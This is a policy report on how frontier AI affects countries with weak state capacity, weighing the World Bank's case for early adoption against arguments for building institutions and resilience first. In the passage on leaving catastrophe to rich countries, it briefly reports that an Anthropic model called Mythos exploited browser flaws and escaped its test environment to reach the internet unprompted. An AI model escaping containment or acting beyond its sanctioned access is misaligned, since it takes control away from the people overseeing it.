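# Frontier AI in Countries with Weak State Capacity and Fragile Institutions

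## What state weakness means and how advanced AI enters a country

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. People usually reach them over the internet, through servers that the developer controls, so a model released in California can have users in Lagos the same day. What those users can do with it depends partly on the state they live under. In some countries, the banks have failed, regulators cannot enforce their own rules, or there is a war. Governments, development lenders and researchers disagree about how advanced AI will affect such countries and how to respond. The evidence is thin because most research on AI in poorer countries comes from relatively stable ones such as India and Ghana.

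### The parts of state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to raise revenue, enforce law, keep order and deliver services. It has four parts. Fiscal capacity is the ability to collect taxes and manage public money. Legal capacity is the ability to make rules and apply them through courts and regulators. Administrative capacity is the ability to do the routine work of running schools, clinics and registries, with trained officials and usable records. Coercive capacity is the ability of the police and army, under government command, to control territory and keep order.

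These parts support one another. A government that cannot tax cannot pay its police for long, and a tax office without police and courts behind it collects little. But the parts can also fail separately, so treating state weakness as a single quantity is a mistake.

Lebanon has skilled engineers, doctors and accountants, but its banks are insolvent. Its failure was once almost purely financial, but it now also involves armed conflict. *New World Disorder* (2026) reports more than 3,000 dead and more than a million displaced since fighting between Israel and Hezbollah resumed in early 2026. In Sudan the failure began with coercion. The army and a rival force have fought each other since 2023, and much of the civil administration has collapsed as a result. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ranked Sudan first on its 2026 watchlist of worsening humanitarian crises (Associated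 Press, 2025).

A country may be entirely peaceful and still have a weak state because it doesn't enforce its laws. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of AI, finds that countries at every income level struggle to enforce data-protection rules, even where the rules look robust on paper. It also finds that regulators in low-income countries cite inadequate budgets as an obstacle much more often than regulators in rich countries do.

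Some political scientists measure a state's authority separately from its legitimacy. The *Codebook Constellations of State Fragility 2.0* documents a dataset that scores independent states on each, so a government can do well on one and badly on the other. The authority score uses indicators such as battle deaths and homicides. Legitimacy is the degree to which people consent to the state holding power.

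These failures affect the use of AI in different ways. A Lebanese programmer may know how to build a service on a frontier model but have no working way to pay for access. An aid agency in Sudan may have the money and the software but no safe road to the clinic. Where the state doesn't enforce its laws, the software arrives easily, but no regulator has the staff to investigate when it harms someone.

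### How the World Bank classifies fragile countries

Most writing on the subject uses the World Bank's list of countries, which changed in mid-2026. Until then, the Bank published a single yearly list of "fragile and conflict-affected situations". The last edition, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, put 21 countries and territories under conflict, including Lebanon, Sudan, Nigeria and Ukraine, and another 17 under institutional and social fragility, ranging from Venezuela and Zimbabwe to Tuvalu.

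In July 2026, the World Bank replaced its old list of fragile and conflict-affected countries with two independent lists (*Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*, 2026). The first holds 24 countries where organised political violence is widespread. A country qualifies when at least 20 percent of its population lives in subnational areas with elevated conflict deaths. The Bank counted these deaths from June 2025 to May 2026 using public data from ACLED, a project that records individual events of political violence. The second list is based on institutions, regardless of war. It covers countries that are eligible for cheap loans and grants from the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, and that score below 3.0 on the CPIA, the Bank's rating of policies and institutions. A fragile or conflict-affected country now means one on either list or both,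 while research from before July 2026 uses the term for countries on the old list.

In *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, Hill, Khadan and Selcuk counted more than 1 billion people in the 39 economies on the 2025 list, a figure that is often quoted. The World Bank report of the same name found that nearly three-quarters of the listed economies had held the label for over a decade. Both figures use the old classification and do not carry over to the 24 countries on the new conflict list, though the second finding probably still holds in substance. Institutions that are weak usually stay weak for a long time, and anyone who proposes to repair them before adopting AI has to take that into account.

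In its strategy for fragile settings for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank (2026) explained why it changed the list. The old list relied on the previous year's deaths and institutional scores, so it gave little warning of future trouble. The institutional score was also a poor measure of fragility. Some countries with fairly good scores deteriorated sharply, while many small island states scored badly but had no violent conflict. The old list therefore gave Tuvalu and Zimbabwe the same label, though they had little else in common.

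The new lists have blind spots of their own:

- **Thresholds.** A country with 19 percent of its people in violent districts stays off the conflict list. In a country that qualifies, as many as 80 percent may live somewhere quiet.
- **Crime.** The Bank leaves organised criminal violence out of its test, on the ground that it has no expertise in law enforcement. The Independent Evaluation Group's *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility*, by the Bank's own evaluators, had already noted that crime and violence are prominent problems in countries off the old list.
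- **Countries at risk.** The Bank tracks countries that might slide into conflict within two or three years, but it does so confidentially, for fear that a public list would become a self-fulfilling prophecy.
- **Banks.** A financial collapse plays no part in the conflict test, and only IDA countries can enter the institutional list. Lebanon has traditionally borrowed from the Bank's ordinary lending arm. A Lebanon at peace, with the same insolvent banks, could therefore be on neither list.

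The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts fragile states differently in its own assessment, *States of Fragility 2025*, so two studies of "fragile states" may cover different states.

### Kinds of AI

"AI" covers several things that behave very differently in a country with a weak state. A frontier model normally stays on its developer's servers, where users send requests and get answers. The developer can see the traffic, change the model or refuse service. According to the World Bank, a small number of companies in just a few economies control the most advanced models.

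An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or supervision. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can adapt the model to a local language or remove its safeguards. But running a large model takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI runs, and compute is scarce in the countries this report covers.

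"Small AI" is the World Bank's term for practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems (*Small AI, Big Impact*, 2026). Some work offline, while others depend on a server. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, reaches pupils by text message on basic phones, but a server composes its replies.

Predictive AI forecasts or scores things. It might predict when the rains will come, which households are poorest or which tax return deserves an audit, but it doesn't generate text or images. Governments already use a lot of it, and the World Bank reports that the AI systems they have deployed, both public-facing and internal, are mainly predictive.

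The categories overlap, since a crop forecaster can be small, predictive and open-weight. The distinctions matter most when someone cites evidence. The World Bank attributes the gains already visible in public services largely to predictive algorithms. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each. This result is hardly evidence of what a frontier chatbot would do in South Sudan, because it came from a predictive system in a country that was not on the Bank's last list of fragile states.

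### Six routes into a country

AI enters a country by at least six routes, so a government cannot control its entry at a single point. The people who make the decisions, pay for the AI and have the power to stop it differ from route to route.

Consumer apps need the least cooperation from others, since anyone with a phone can install a chatbot without asking permission. Users of the free version pay only for data, and the company covers the rest. A better version requires a subscription and a payment card that works abroad. A government can order telecom operators to block an app, though determined users often get around the block, and the supplier can refuse to serve the country (geographic restriction). One in five small firms in a World Bank survey of six developing economies already uses chatbots, but the poorest countries are much further behind. Less than one percent of ChatGPT use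 comes from low-income countries, the World Bank notes, although they have somewhat under a tenth of the world's people. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are still offline.

Officials use these apps too. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, describes adoption as often informal and limited to single tasks, with "shadow AI" spreading faster than the guidance for it. Officials may therefore be using frontier AI before any minister has approved it.

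Developers get access to frontier models through paid programming access. A local company writes software that sends requests to a model through an interface known as an API, and the supplier charges by the amount of text processed. The company decides whether to use the model and pays for it, normally in foreign currency. The supplier can cut the company off by cancelling its account, and a bank can in effect do the same by refusing to process the payment. Patients or farmers who use the finished service may not know that it depends on a foreign firm until it stops working.

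Cloud contracts are larger and slower. A ministry, bank or telephone company rents storage, computing and AI models from one provider, often for years. Senior officials or executives sign, and the public budget, the firm's customers or a foreign lender pays. The provider can suspend service, and its home government can force it to do so through sanctions or export controls. The customer can formally leave too, but its records and software may be so tied to the provider that leaving means rebuilding the system. The World Bank therefore advises countries to buy from several suppliers and insist that the parts be replaceable.

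When a model can be downloaded, the user holds most of the control, not the developer. Anyone with a decent connection and a suitable machine, whether a university clinic or an armed group, can copy an open-weight model. They need to pay only for the hardware, the electricity and someone competent to run it. The developer can withhold the next version but cannot recall existing copies, and a licence that forbids certain uses has little effect where no court will enforce it. A government could in principle seize the machines.

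Donor projects matter more in fragile countries than elsewhere because outsiders pay for so much. In the 2025 financial year, 51 percent of IDA's financing went to countries affected by fragility, conflict or violence, according to the World Bank. The donor and the government usually choose a project together, and if the money is a loan, the country repays it. In what the Bank calls acute crises, it cannot work through the government and instead pays third parties such as international organisations. An AI tool can then reach clinics or cash-aid offices with little involvement from the national authorities. They may still obstruct the project locally, but such projects more often end because funding runs out. Humanitarian funding fell by half in 2025, the Associated Press reported. Project funding suits AI poorly even in calmer places. The World Bank finds that the traditional project model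 produces poor results with rising costs.

Security procurement is the route least open to outside scrutiny. An army, police force or intelligence service acquires face recognition, phone surveillance or drones with automated targeting, either from its own budget, on credit or as a gift from an ally. Even a state that cannot run a land registry may be able to buy a surveillance system. Parliaments and courts should be able to stop such deals, but the decisions are often secret, and in a weak state these institutions may never learn of them, so the most likely check is the exporting country's licensing office.

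### Complements, and three positions

A country can gain access to AI without benefiting from it. Economists class AI with steam power, electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that affects the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Such technologies bring benefits only when combined with other things, called complements. An electric motor did little for a factory until the owner rearranged the machines around it. For AI, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) names power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality as the gaps that governments must close. AI also needs good data. Some tools need far fewer of these complements than others. A rainfall forecast sent by text message needs a phone signal and a farmer who trusts it. Software that identifies tax evaders needs a register of taxpayers, honest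 auditors and a court that will make people pay, so it depends on most of the state capacity that weak states lack.

Different readings of these facts lead to three positions on what to do. The first is that fragile countries should adopt AI now, starting with cheap, narrow tools, because it can supply expertise that their states will not otherwise provide for decades. The second is that institutions, infrastructure and skills must come first, because without them AI yields little and nobody can check the harm it does. The third is that the main danger is dependence on foreign companies and governments that can change the terms or withdraw the service, and that reducing this dependence should govern every other choice.

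## The case for adopting AI before institutions are repaired

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, makes the fullest case for adopting AI now. In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, puts the case more boldly than the chapters do, calling AI a lifeline that poor countries should grasp before it slips away. He is writing about all low- and middle-income countries, and most of their 6.8 billion people don't live in fragile states, so his argument applies less directly to countries like Sudan or Lebanon.

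### The argument and its premises

Set out step by step, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Poor countries have too few doctors, teachers, agronomists and trained officials, and the shortage does great harm.
2. Training enough of them takes a generation and costs more than these countries can spend.
3. AI can already do some of what these experts do, at low cost.
4. Enough useful AI tools work with the power, phones, records and institutions that poor countries have today.
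5. Waiting would cost more than the harm that early adoption is likely to do.
6. So poor countries should adopt AI now and improve their foundations as they go.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in rich countries. Training a physician takes almost a decade, and repairing weak institutions takes at least as long, so a farmer who needs a working ministry of agriculture may not see one in their lifetime.

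Only the third premise is new. Earlier software followed explicit rules, so it could run a payroll but could not diagnose a diseased crop from a blurred photograph. Experts make such judgments from experience and often cannot explain how. AI learns patterns from examples, so it can imitate some of that judgment.

The World Bank treats a job as a bundle of tasks and describes several ways AI can help where skilled workers are scarce. If AI takes over the hardest tasks in a job, people with less training can do the rest. AI can also help junior workers do tasks that once needed a specialist. For example, a junior extension officer, who advises farmers on the government's behalf, might identify a pest and leave the agronomist free for other work. AI can also speed up existing work, such as marking students' work. Economists expect a technology to help most where the thing it supplements is scarcest,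 so in theory the poorest countries should gain the most. The Bank concedes that causal evidence for these effects is still developing.

Gill supports the fifth premise by comparing Britain and India. Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. He concludes that passivity does too much harm, and he sees little time to prepare because AI is spreading faster than steam or electricity did. But Britain ruled India for much of that period, so India is a poor example of a country that fell behind because it chose to be cautious.

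### Capabilities, concentration and complements

The World Bank holds that AI's value to a poor country depends on three factors. One is capabilities, meaning the expert tasks that AI can perform or assist with.

AI is concentrated in a few companies that control the chips, data centres and most advanced models. The big American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. Everyone else therefore depends on them, but also gets to use what they have paid for. The price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. Many developers also release open-weight models, though the share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. By the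 Bank's reasoning, the possibility that this access may not last is another reason to adopt AI quickly.

The third factor is complements, the other things a tool needs in order to work. According to the Bank, any tool needs power, a connection, people who can use it and decent regulation, and a tool from abroad also needs local data and local engineers to adapt it. In Thai clinics, an eye-screening tool from Google Health rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from its training conditions.

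The Bank concludes from these factors that countries should first adopt tools that already exist, then adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions, and only later advance, which means building frontier models of their own. Few countries can afford to advance. The Bank expects the largest benefits from adaptation, which can be as simple as linking an existing model to a collection of local documents that it searches before answering.

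The weakest states can manage to adopt AI, but the Bank warns that adoption alone is not enough. Adapting AI takes computing power, digitised local data and technical staff, and a country at war is likely to be short of all three. The most plausible solution is for somebody else to do the adapting. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model in five African languages, and a health ministry could build on that model wherever people speak one of them.

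### Why small, predictive, replaceable and voluntary

More specifically, the World Bank favors small AI because it suits places where complements such as reliable power and connectivity are scarce. But only tools that run entirely on the user's device keep working when the network fails or the supplier leaves. One is Nuru, which diagnoses diseased leaves on a phone without a connection.

The Bank also prefers predictive AI in government back offices to chatbots that deal with the public. One reason is that mistakes in clinics, schools and courts can do serious harm. Another comes from its survey of governments, whose twelve low-income respondents include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Poorer governments mostly cited a lack of skills and connectivity as obstacles to AI in public-facing services. For internal use, they cited data quality and availability. Back offices can avoid the first set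 of problems, since their staff may have power and a connection even when a rural clinic has neither.

The second still applies to this advice. The Bank's example is Kenya, where the judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators. Kenya already had the mediators and a record of the cases. A government that has lost its files to war has no records to train such a system on. The advice fits fragile states better when the data come from outside the state, as with weather forecasts and satellite images.

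Buying from several replaceable suppliers limits dependence on any one country. Gill cites as models India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, payment networks that let many banks and apps share one underlying system. The Bank thinks full independence costs too much and achieves too little, because a national data centre would still run on foreign chips. It admits that parts from different suppliers may not work together and may come with conflicting rules.

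Voluntary industry standards appeal to the Bank because governments with few regulators can adopt them ready-made. Technical experts write the standards and can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a law. More than 800 standards related to AI already exist or are in preparation. The Bank concedes that companies may neglect social harms when preventing them would reduce profits, and that poor countries have little say in the drafting. Where standards fall short, it falls back on existing law. Senegal's data-protection commission, for example, blocked the use of face recognition to monitor employees, but such enforcement requires a regulator with the staff and authority to act.

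### Leaving catastrophe to the rich

Gill advises developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". He writes that their own question is whether they will again arrive late to a technological revolution. He offers little argument for dividing the concerns this way. The World Bank's overview adds that nobody knows how far AI will advance, and that its results in poor countries will depend more on how widely and well people use it than on how capable it becomes.

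A better argument is that Burundi has no frontier developer to regulate and little influence over those abroad. It also has few officials to spare, and any time they spend on controlling superhuman AI is taken from problems that Burundi can do something about.

This is a reasonable case for not setting up a research programme, but it doesn't show that frontier risks concern only rich countries. A catastrophe would spread beyond the countries that caused it, and lesser dangers from the same models arrive sooner. The Bank itself describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major web browser tested. During testing, Mythos also escaped its closed environment and reached the internet without anyone asking it to. A government that leaves the research to others still needs people who can restore the treasury's computers after an attack. High-income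 countries have more than 500 teams that respond to computer attacks, while only six low-income countries have a team in the leading international forum for such work.

### What the job estimates measure

Gill writes that developing countries have more to gain from AI than rich ones and less to fear. He bases much of this claim on estimates of how many jobs AI could replace or improve. His foreword and the press release from the World Bank (2026) give different numbers.

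| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate (foreword) | less than a tenth | more than a third |
| AI could automate (press release) | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could enhance (foreword) | one in six | slightly more |
| AI could enhance (press release) | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Three of the four pairs agree, allowing for rounding. The exception is automation in rich countries, where Gill's figure is more than twice the other.

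According to the World Bank's overview, the percentages are based on an index from the International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute, which scores how far generative AI could technically perform the tasks in each occupation. The Bank applied the index to employment in 137 countries, 17 of them low-income. It treats highly exposed jobs as ones AI might automate and moderately exposed jobs as ones AI might improve.

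Gill's "more than a third" does not fit this method. Even the two exposed groups together make up only 32.9 percent of jobs in rich countries. The Bank notes that studies with a looser cut-off, which count every occupation above the median score, find higher exposure. Gill may have had such a measure in mind, but the foreword doesn't name one, so the 14.2 percent figure is the one to use.

On those numbers, developing countries have between three and four jobs that AI could improve for each one it could automate, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries. That supports Gill's claim that poor countries have less to fear, although the jobs at risk, in call centres and back offices, are often a route into the middle class.

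The job estimates give much weaker support to the claim that developing countries have more to gain. The index describes how AI could affect a job but doesn't account for whether the office has electricity. It also covers only generative AI, while the Bank's own advice favours predictive tools. The Bank's growth estimates suggest that rich countries would gain more. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth by 2.4 percentage points a year in advanced economies and by 0.8 points in developing ones. At current rates of adoption, the Bank expects the productivity benefit to be more than twice as large in rich countries. Gill could reply, correctly, that medical advice from AI matters more where there is no doctor, but the job estimates don't measure that.

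### The weakest premise

The argument's weakest premise is the fourth, that enough useful tools will work under present conditions. The World Bank states in its main messages that AI works best where infrastructure is reliable, schools are good and institutions are strong, and that developing countries are often short of all three. Its researchers also found that people use chatbots more in countries with effective governments and good regulation, even after allowing for income. This is a correlation, and it concerns use rather than benefit, but it is some evidence against the view that repairing institutions can safely wait.

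Harmful uses seem to need fewer complements than helpful ones. A scammer who fakes the voice of someone's relative needs only a phone and a victim. The World Bank accepts that harmful capabilities can spread fast where complements are missing, and that weak checks make the damage worse. If so, early adoption in a fragile state could bring harm before it brings benefits.

The Bank responds that AI becomes more useful as its complements improve, but can help before they are all in place. A farmer with a basic phone can already get advice by voice call. She can get more with a smartphone and a steady connection, and more still once developers have local data to work with. A country can therefore start with the uses that suit its present conditions while it builds the missing complements. Waiting until everything is in place would deprive people of help that requires very little of it.

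This is a good answer for some tools, but it is an argument for choosing tools carefully, and it covers less than Gill promises. In his foreword he also looks forward to courts with radically smaller caseloads, which is possible only where courts function. The World Bank says in its press release that none of the promised gains is possible without "first investing in the basics", and the basics it then discusses are mainly electricity and internet access. So the Bank does put physical foundations first, and its willingness to proceed without foundations applies mostly to institutional ones. It has little evidence from places where institutions have collapsed. Of the six developing countries in its survey of firms, only Nigeria was on its last list of fragile states.

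### AI as a means of building the state

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, advises governments on reform. In *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), the Institute hopes that AI will strengthen weak states, whereas the World Bank mostly looks for tools that those states can manage.

Its historical models are Germany and Japan, which caught up with the leaders of the first wave of industrial invention by adopting proven technologies and reorganising their governments to use them. Poor countries today have fewer old computer systems to replace, so the Institute thinks they could leapfrog richer ones. Officials would start by using AI for routine work such as checking payrolls, verifying purchases and sorting cases. That would free staff and money for better records, which would make further uses possible.

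The Tony Blair Institute's clearest example comes from the Philippines, where it helped the environment department find landslides in satellite images. The landslide inventory went from covering 0.3 percent of the country's land to 19 percent, and the time for analysis fell from a week to two hours. This increased the state's administrative capacity, because officials can now see hazards they previously missed. But it will protect people only if somebody enforces a building code on the dangerous slopes.

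Ukraine is a harder test, since it is at war. Its government has built AI into Diia, the platform citizens use to deal with the state, and has added an assistant called Diia.AI. Yet the Institute itself credits this success less to the tools than to political leadership and a digital ministry with the power to set standards across government. The ministry made the AI possible, so Ukraine's success counts against the leapfrogging argument that countries can adopt AI before repairing their institutions.

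The Institute comes close to admitting this. It writes that AI works only where governments already have the institutional and digital foundations for it, and that many of the savings from automating routine work come more from orderly processes and reliable data than from advanced AI. It tells leaders that, until those foundations exist, they should avoid multiplying pilot projects that have no path to wider use. A government in Sudan's condition that followed this advice would deploy very little AI for now and would work on records, electricity and procurement instead.

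## The case for building institutions and resilience first

The Tony Blair Institute's advice to hold back until the foundations exist comes close to the opposing view. On that view, AI does little good in a weak state, because nobody can act on its results, and does more harm there than elsewhere, because nobody can correct its mistakes or stop people misusing it. Three separate arguments support this:

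- AI cannot replace the institutions it depends on.
- The usual rules for governing AI assume a state that can enforce them, even in a crisis.
- Companies that judge a model's risks by the defences of rich countries ignore the places that have no such defences.

The arguments call for different remedies, and a reply that defeats one can leave the others standing.

### AI cannot replace institutions

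In *Towards a Socio-technical and Responsible AI Transformation in Lebanon*, a working paper from the American University of Beirut, Abu Salem and Saade (2025) argue that technology cannot create the institutions and sustained collective effort that a working society depends on. They write that countries in structural collapse often hope AI will spare them deep reform and long-term investment in education, and they warn against treating it as a shortcut.

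The general claim that institutions should come first is hard to test. Its proponents also make a more specific claim, that a prediction has value only if somebody acts on it in time. If AI forecasts a network failure and no one repairs the equipment, the forecast achieves nothing. Suppose a ministry acts on one warning in ten. Improving the accuracy of its warnings from 70 to 90 percent raises the number that are both correct and acted on from 7 in 100 to 9 in 100. If the ministry kept the less accurate software but acted on half its warnings, the number would be 35. These figures are invented, but they show why better AI may be a poor investment where the response is weak.

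Abu Salem and Saade add two difficulties that are acute in Lebanon. Power cuts mean that only institutions with a secure electricity supply can use AI reliably at scale. Models also perform worse when conditions no longer resemble their training data, as happens after an economic collapse or a mass displacement. A model built on data from greater Beirut may fail for refugees in the countryside. Fragile countries suffer such shocks often, so their models are likely to fail when people need them most.

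Abu Salem and Saade still favour some uses of AI. They recommend very small models that run on local machines, and software that shows its uncertainty, for example by estimating that a family needs between $60 and $100 in aid instead of exactly $80. They also want Lebanon to create at least five new bodies, including an AI oversight authority, a data ethics board and a corruption analytics hub. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise, because a state that cannot staff its existing regulators will struggle to staff five more.

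The argument holds despite this problem. It implies that governments should first ask who will act on a tool's output and whether a cheaper method without AI would do. Donors who pay for a forecast should also pay for the repair crew that acts on it. Developers should build tools that keep working through a power cut and pass doubtful cases to a person.

### Rules that fail under stress

In *Managing the AI Future*, a commentary for the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) does not dispute the standard principles of AI governance, such as transparency and human oversight, but objects that they assume institutions can enforce them over time. She calls the result an "institutional mirage", in which a system looks well governed on paper but its oversight depends on connections, records and officials that a crisis can remove.

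Her example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which has money and a functioning government. Its digital payroll serves more than 800,000 people, and the region suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. She asks what would happen if the government added AI to the payroll and the software withheld a salary it had flagged as suspicious. On an ordinary day, the employee would complain and a clerk would check the file. But if an attack had cut the connection, the clerk couldn't open the file and the family would go unpaid. The case is hypothetical, so it shows how oversight could fail but not how often it does.

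Direct evidence is scarce. *A Mixed-Methods Governance Framework for Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Developing Public Sectors* (Baharum and Albaour, 2026) makes a similar argument about Libya, but its survey covered only 15 people. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of 36 African countries. It found that 83 percent had dedicated cybercrime laws, while 94 percent of agencies lacked adequate tools for digital forensics. The survey concerns cybercrime and mixes stable countries with fragile ones, but it shows a wide gap between having a law and being able to enforce it, even where there is no war.

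Aqrawi-Whitcomb's remedy is to put safeguards into the contract, because a government loses its leverage once it depends on the system. She wants four of them:

- a data sheet that states the system's sources and known limits
- a log of its decisions
- a named person who can pause or reverse a decision
- a plan for operating when data, connections or staff run short

She keeps the list short because heavier requirements would shut out local firms. Governments would set the conditions and vendors would build them in. Donors would count accountability as part of the cost of deployment.

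However, a contract also has to be enforced, and a ministry that cannot sue a foreign vendor may never receive the log it was promised. The safeguards most likely to survive are those that officials can operate themselves, such as a switch that restores last month's payroll list. Her proposal therefore suits governments that function but face repeated shocks, like Kurdistan's, better than places where public authority has largely gone.

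### Release decisions and uneven defences

The third argument is about decisions made far from the countries that bear the consequences. Many people who work on AI policy accept that some dangerous capabilities will spread, and want societies to become more resilient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Its examples include plans for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

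*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm as the last step in a chain, after someone develops a capability, it becomes available, and someone uses it dangerously. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm while taking the capability and its spread as given.

Good defences in one country are not enough to justify a bolder release, because a model can reach most of the world within days while the defences stay in the country that built them. The total expected harm from a release is the sum of the expected harm in every country. Better defences in Britain reduce the expected harm there but may do nothing to reduce it in Somalia. A developer that looks only at well-defended countries will therefore underestimate the total.

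Some defences built in one country can protect others. One company can write a software patch that protects computers everywhere, provided somebody installs it, but hospitals and experienced investigators are much harder to copy.

Ogden (2026), in *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, thinks this gap is already visible in banking. Banks in rich countries are rushing to patch newly found flaws, sometimes so clumsily that they cause outages. He calls the reaction in low- and middle-income countries "materially indistinguishable from zero". His own example of Ghana shows that this is too sweeping, but the difference in preparation is real. According to World Bank figures in *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, 77 percent of the developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity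 capacity, compared with 12 percent of high-income countries. The comparison is uneven because the second figure covers high-income countries at every level of risk.

To account for these differences, developers would need a way to measure them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing each country in three respects. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poverty and reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training and security standards. Developers could then adjust their safeguards by country, for instance by making a model refuse more requests where cyber defences are poor.

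The framework has so far been tried only on Australia. Even there, the assessment had no baseline for judging whether the country was resilient enough and no cybersecurity index with usable detail. The data for South Sudan would probably be much worse.

If the argument is right, developers should assess a release by the harm it could do in the countries least able to cope with it, and help defenders there before releasing the model. Governments that regulate developers should count harm abroad as well as at home. Donors should pay for incident-response teams, laboratories and hospitals, which would be useful even if the feared attacks never came.

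### The same fraud in two countries

Suppose a new model makes it much easier for criminals to impersonate bank customers. In each of two countries, a gang uses it to steal $200 apiece from 1,000 people a month. In the first country, banks can freeze suspicious accounts within hours and the police have trained investigators. The second country has neither safeguard. The figures below are again invented.

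| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen each month | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Months before the gang is stopped | 1 | 12 |
| Share of the money recovered | half | none |
| Final loss | $100,000 | $2.4 million |

The model and the number of victims per month are the same in both countries, but the loss is 24 times larger in the second, mostly because of the difference in time.

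Real conditions in parts of Africa resemble the second column. INTERPOL found that banks could spot suspicious transactions but not freeze accounts without a court order, which often took weeks or months. Many countries had fewer than ten people in their cybercrime units. Reported losses across the continent rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026).

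It is uncertain how much of this involves AI. INTERPOL puts AI's share at 55 percent of cases, but it calculated that figure by adding the 47 percent of survey respondents who answered "occasionally" to the 8 percent who answered "frequently". The figure therefore seems to be a share of respondents rather than of cases.

Defences in one country can also push crime into another. Nigeria linked phone lines to national identity records, and fraud there fell significantly in 2024. According to INTERPOL, the hotspots moved in 2025 to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where criminals exploited gaps in identity checks. If criminals respond to AI safeguards the same way, stronger defences in rich countries could leave poor ones worse off.

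In Ghana, a more stable country, institutions were able to respond when cyberattacks disrupted mobile banking on Friday, November 27, 2026. By Sunday the central bank had announced limits on transactions and was working with the cybersecurity authority, banks and payment companies to restore services (*Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks*, The New Statesman, 2026). The limits inconvenienced customers, but a country without a functioning central bank could not have imposed them.

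The weakest states have some protection because they have less digital money to steal, but that protection is shrinking. Ogden notes that nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal financial account, and that small rural lenders connect to larger banks, so an attack on one can spread to the others.

The gap could be even wider for a biological attack, because infections multiply while they go unnoticed. A country with good laboratories and spare hospital beds has a chance to contain an outbreak early, while one with very few doctors may not recognise it until it has spread. But a weak state may also have fewer people with the skills and equipment to mount an attack. This part of the case rests on reasoning about health systems, so it deserves less confidence than the part about fraud.

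### The cost of delay

The most serious objection is that waiting also kills people. A health ministry that starts to work in 2045 can't help a patient who dies this year for lack of a diagnosis. The World Bank says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments act swiftly. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the same urgency. That comparison of a decade with a century is a slogan rather than a measurement, but the moral point doesn't depend on it.

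How much harm a delay does depends on its length and on what the tool would have done in the meantime. Since weak institutions usually take many years to repair, a ban on using AI until they recover would be indefensible. The reply is a strong argument against such a ban but a weak one against Aqrawi-Whitcomb, who says she doesn't want to slow adoption and whose four safeguards should take far less time than rebuilding a state.

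The argument that AI cannot replace institutions is a stronger reason to delay some tools than others. A farmer who receives a good rain forecast can change her planting date without help from the state, so delaying the forecast costs her money. Delaying software that detects tax evasion does little harm where no court will make anyone pay. Medical diagnosis falls in between, because learning that you have tuberculosis helps only if a clinic has the drugs. The World Bank partly concedes this when it advises adapting imported tools to local institutions.

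The reply is a partly persuasive argument against holding back a powerful model, because people lose its medical advice along with its dangerous abilities. But the World Bank's Gill has himself weakened it by saying of AI that poor countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. If he is right, those countries would lose little by waiting a few months for the most capable model.

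### Informal use and open weights

Another objection is that citizens and officials already use AI without asking anyone. They do, though still on a small scale in the poorest countries, and any plan that assumes governments can choose whether AI arrives will fail. But governments must still decide what to build into their own services, because people cannot opt out of the system that pays their salary the way they can ignore a chatbot. If anything, informal use makes resilience more urgent, since scammers can also use AI without government approval.

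The open-weight reply is strongest against adjusting safeguards by country. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the same model in Khartoum or Canberra. Even if the model stays on the developer's servers, stricter settings for users in Sudan would not protect Sudanese people from a criminal in another country. So Gandhi and colleagues offer a reasonable way to decide where help should go, but a poor way to contain misuse.

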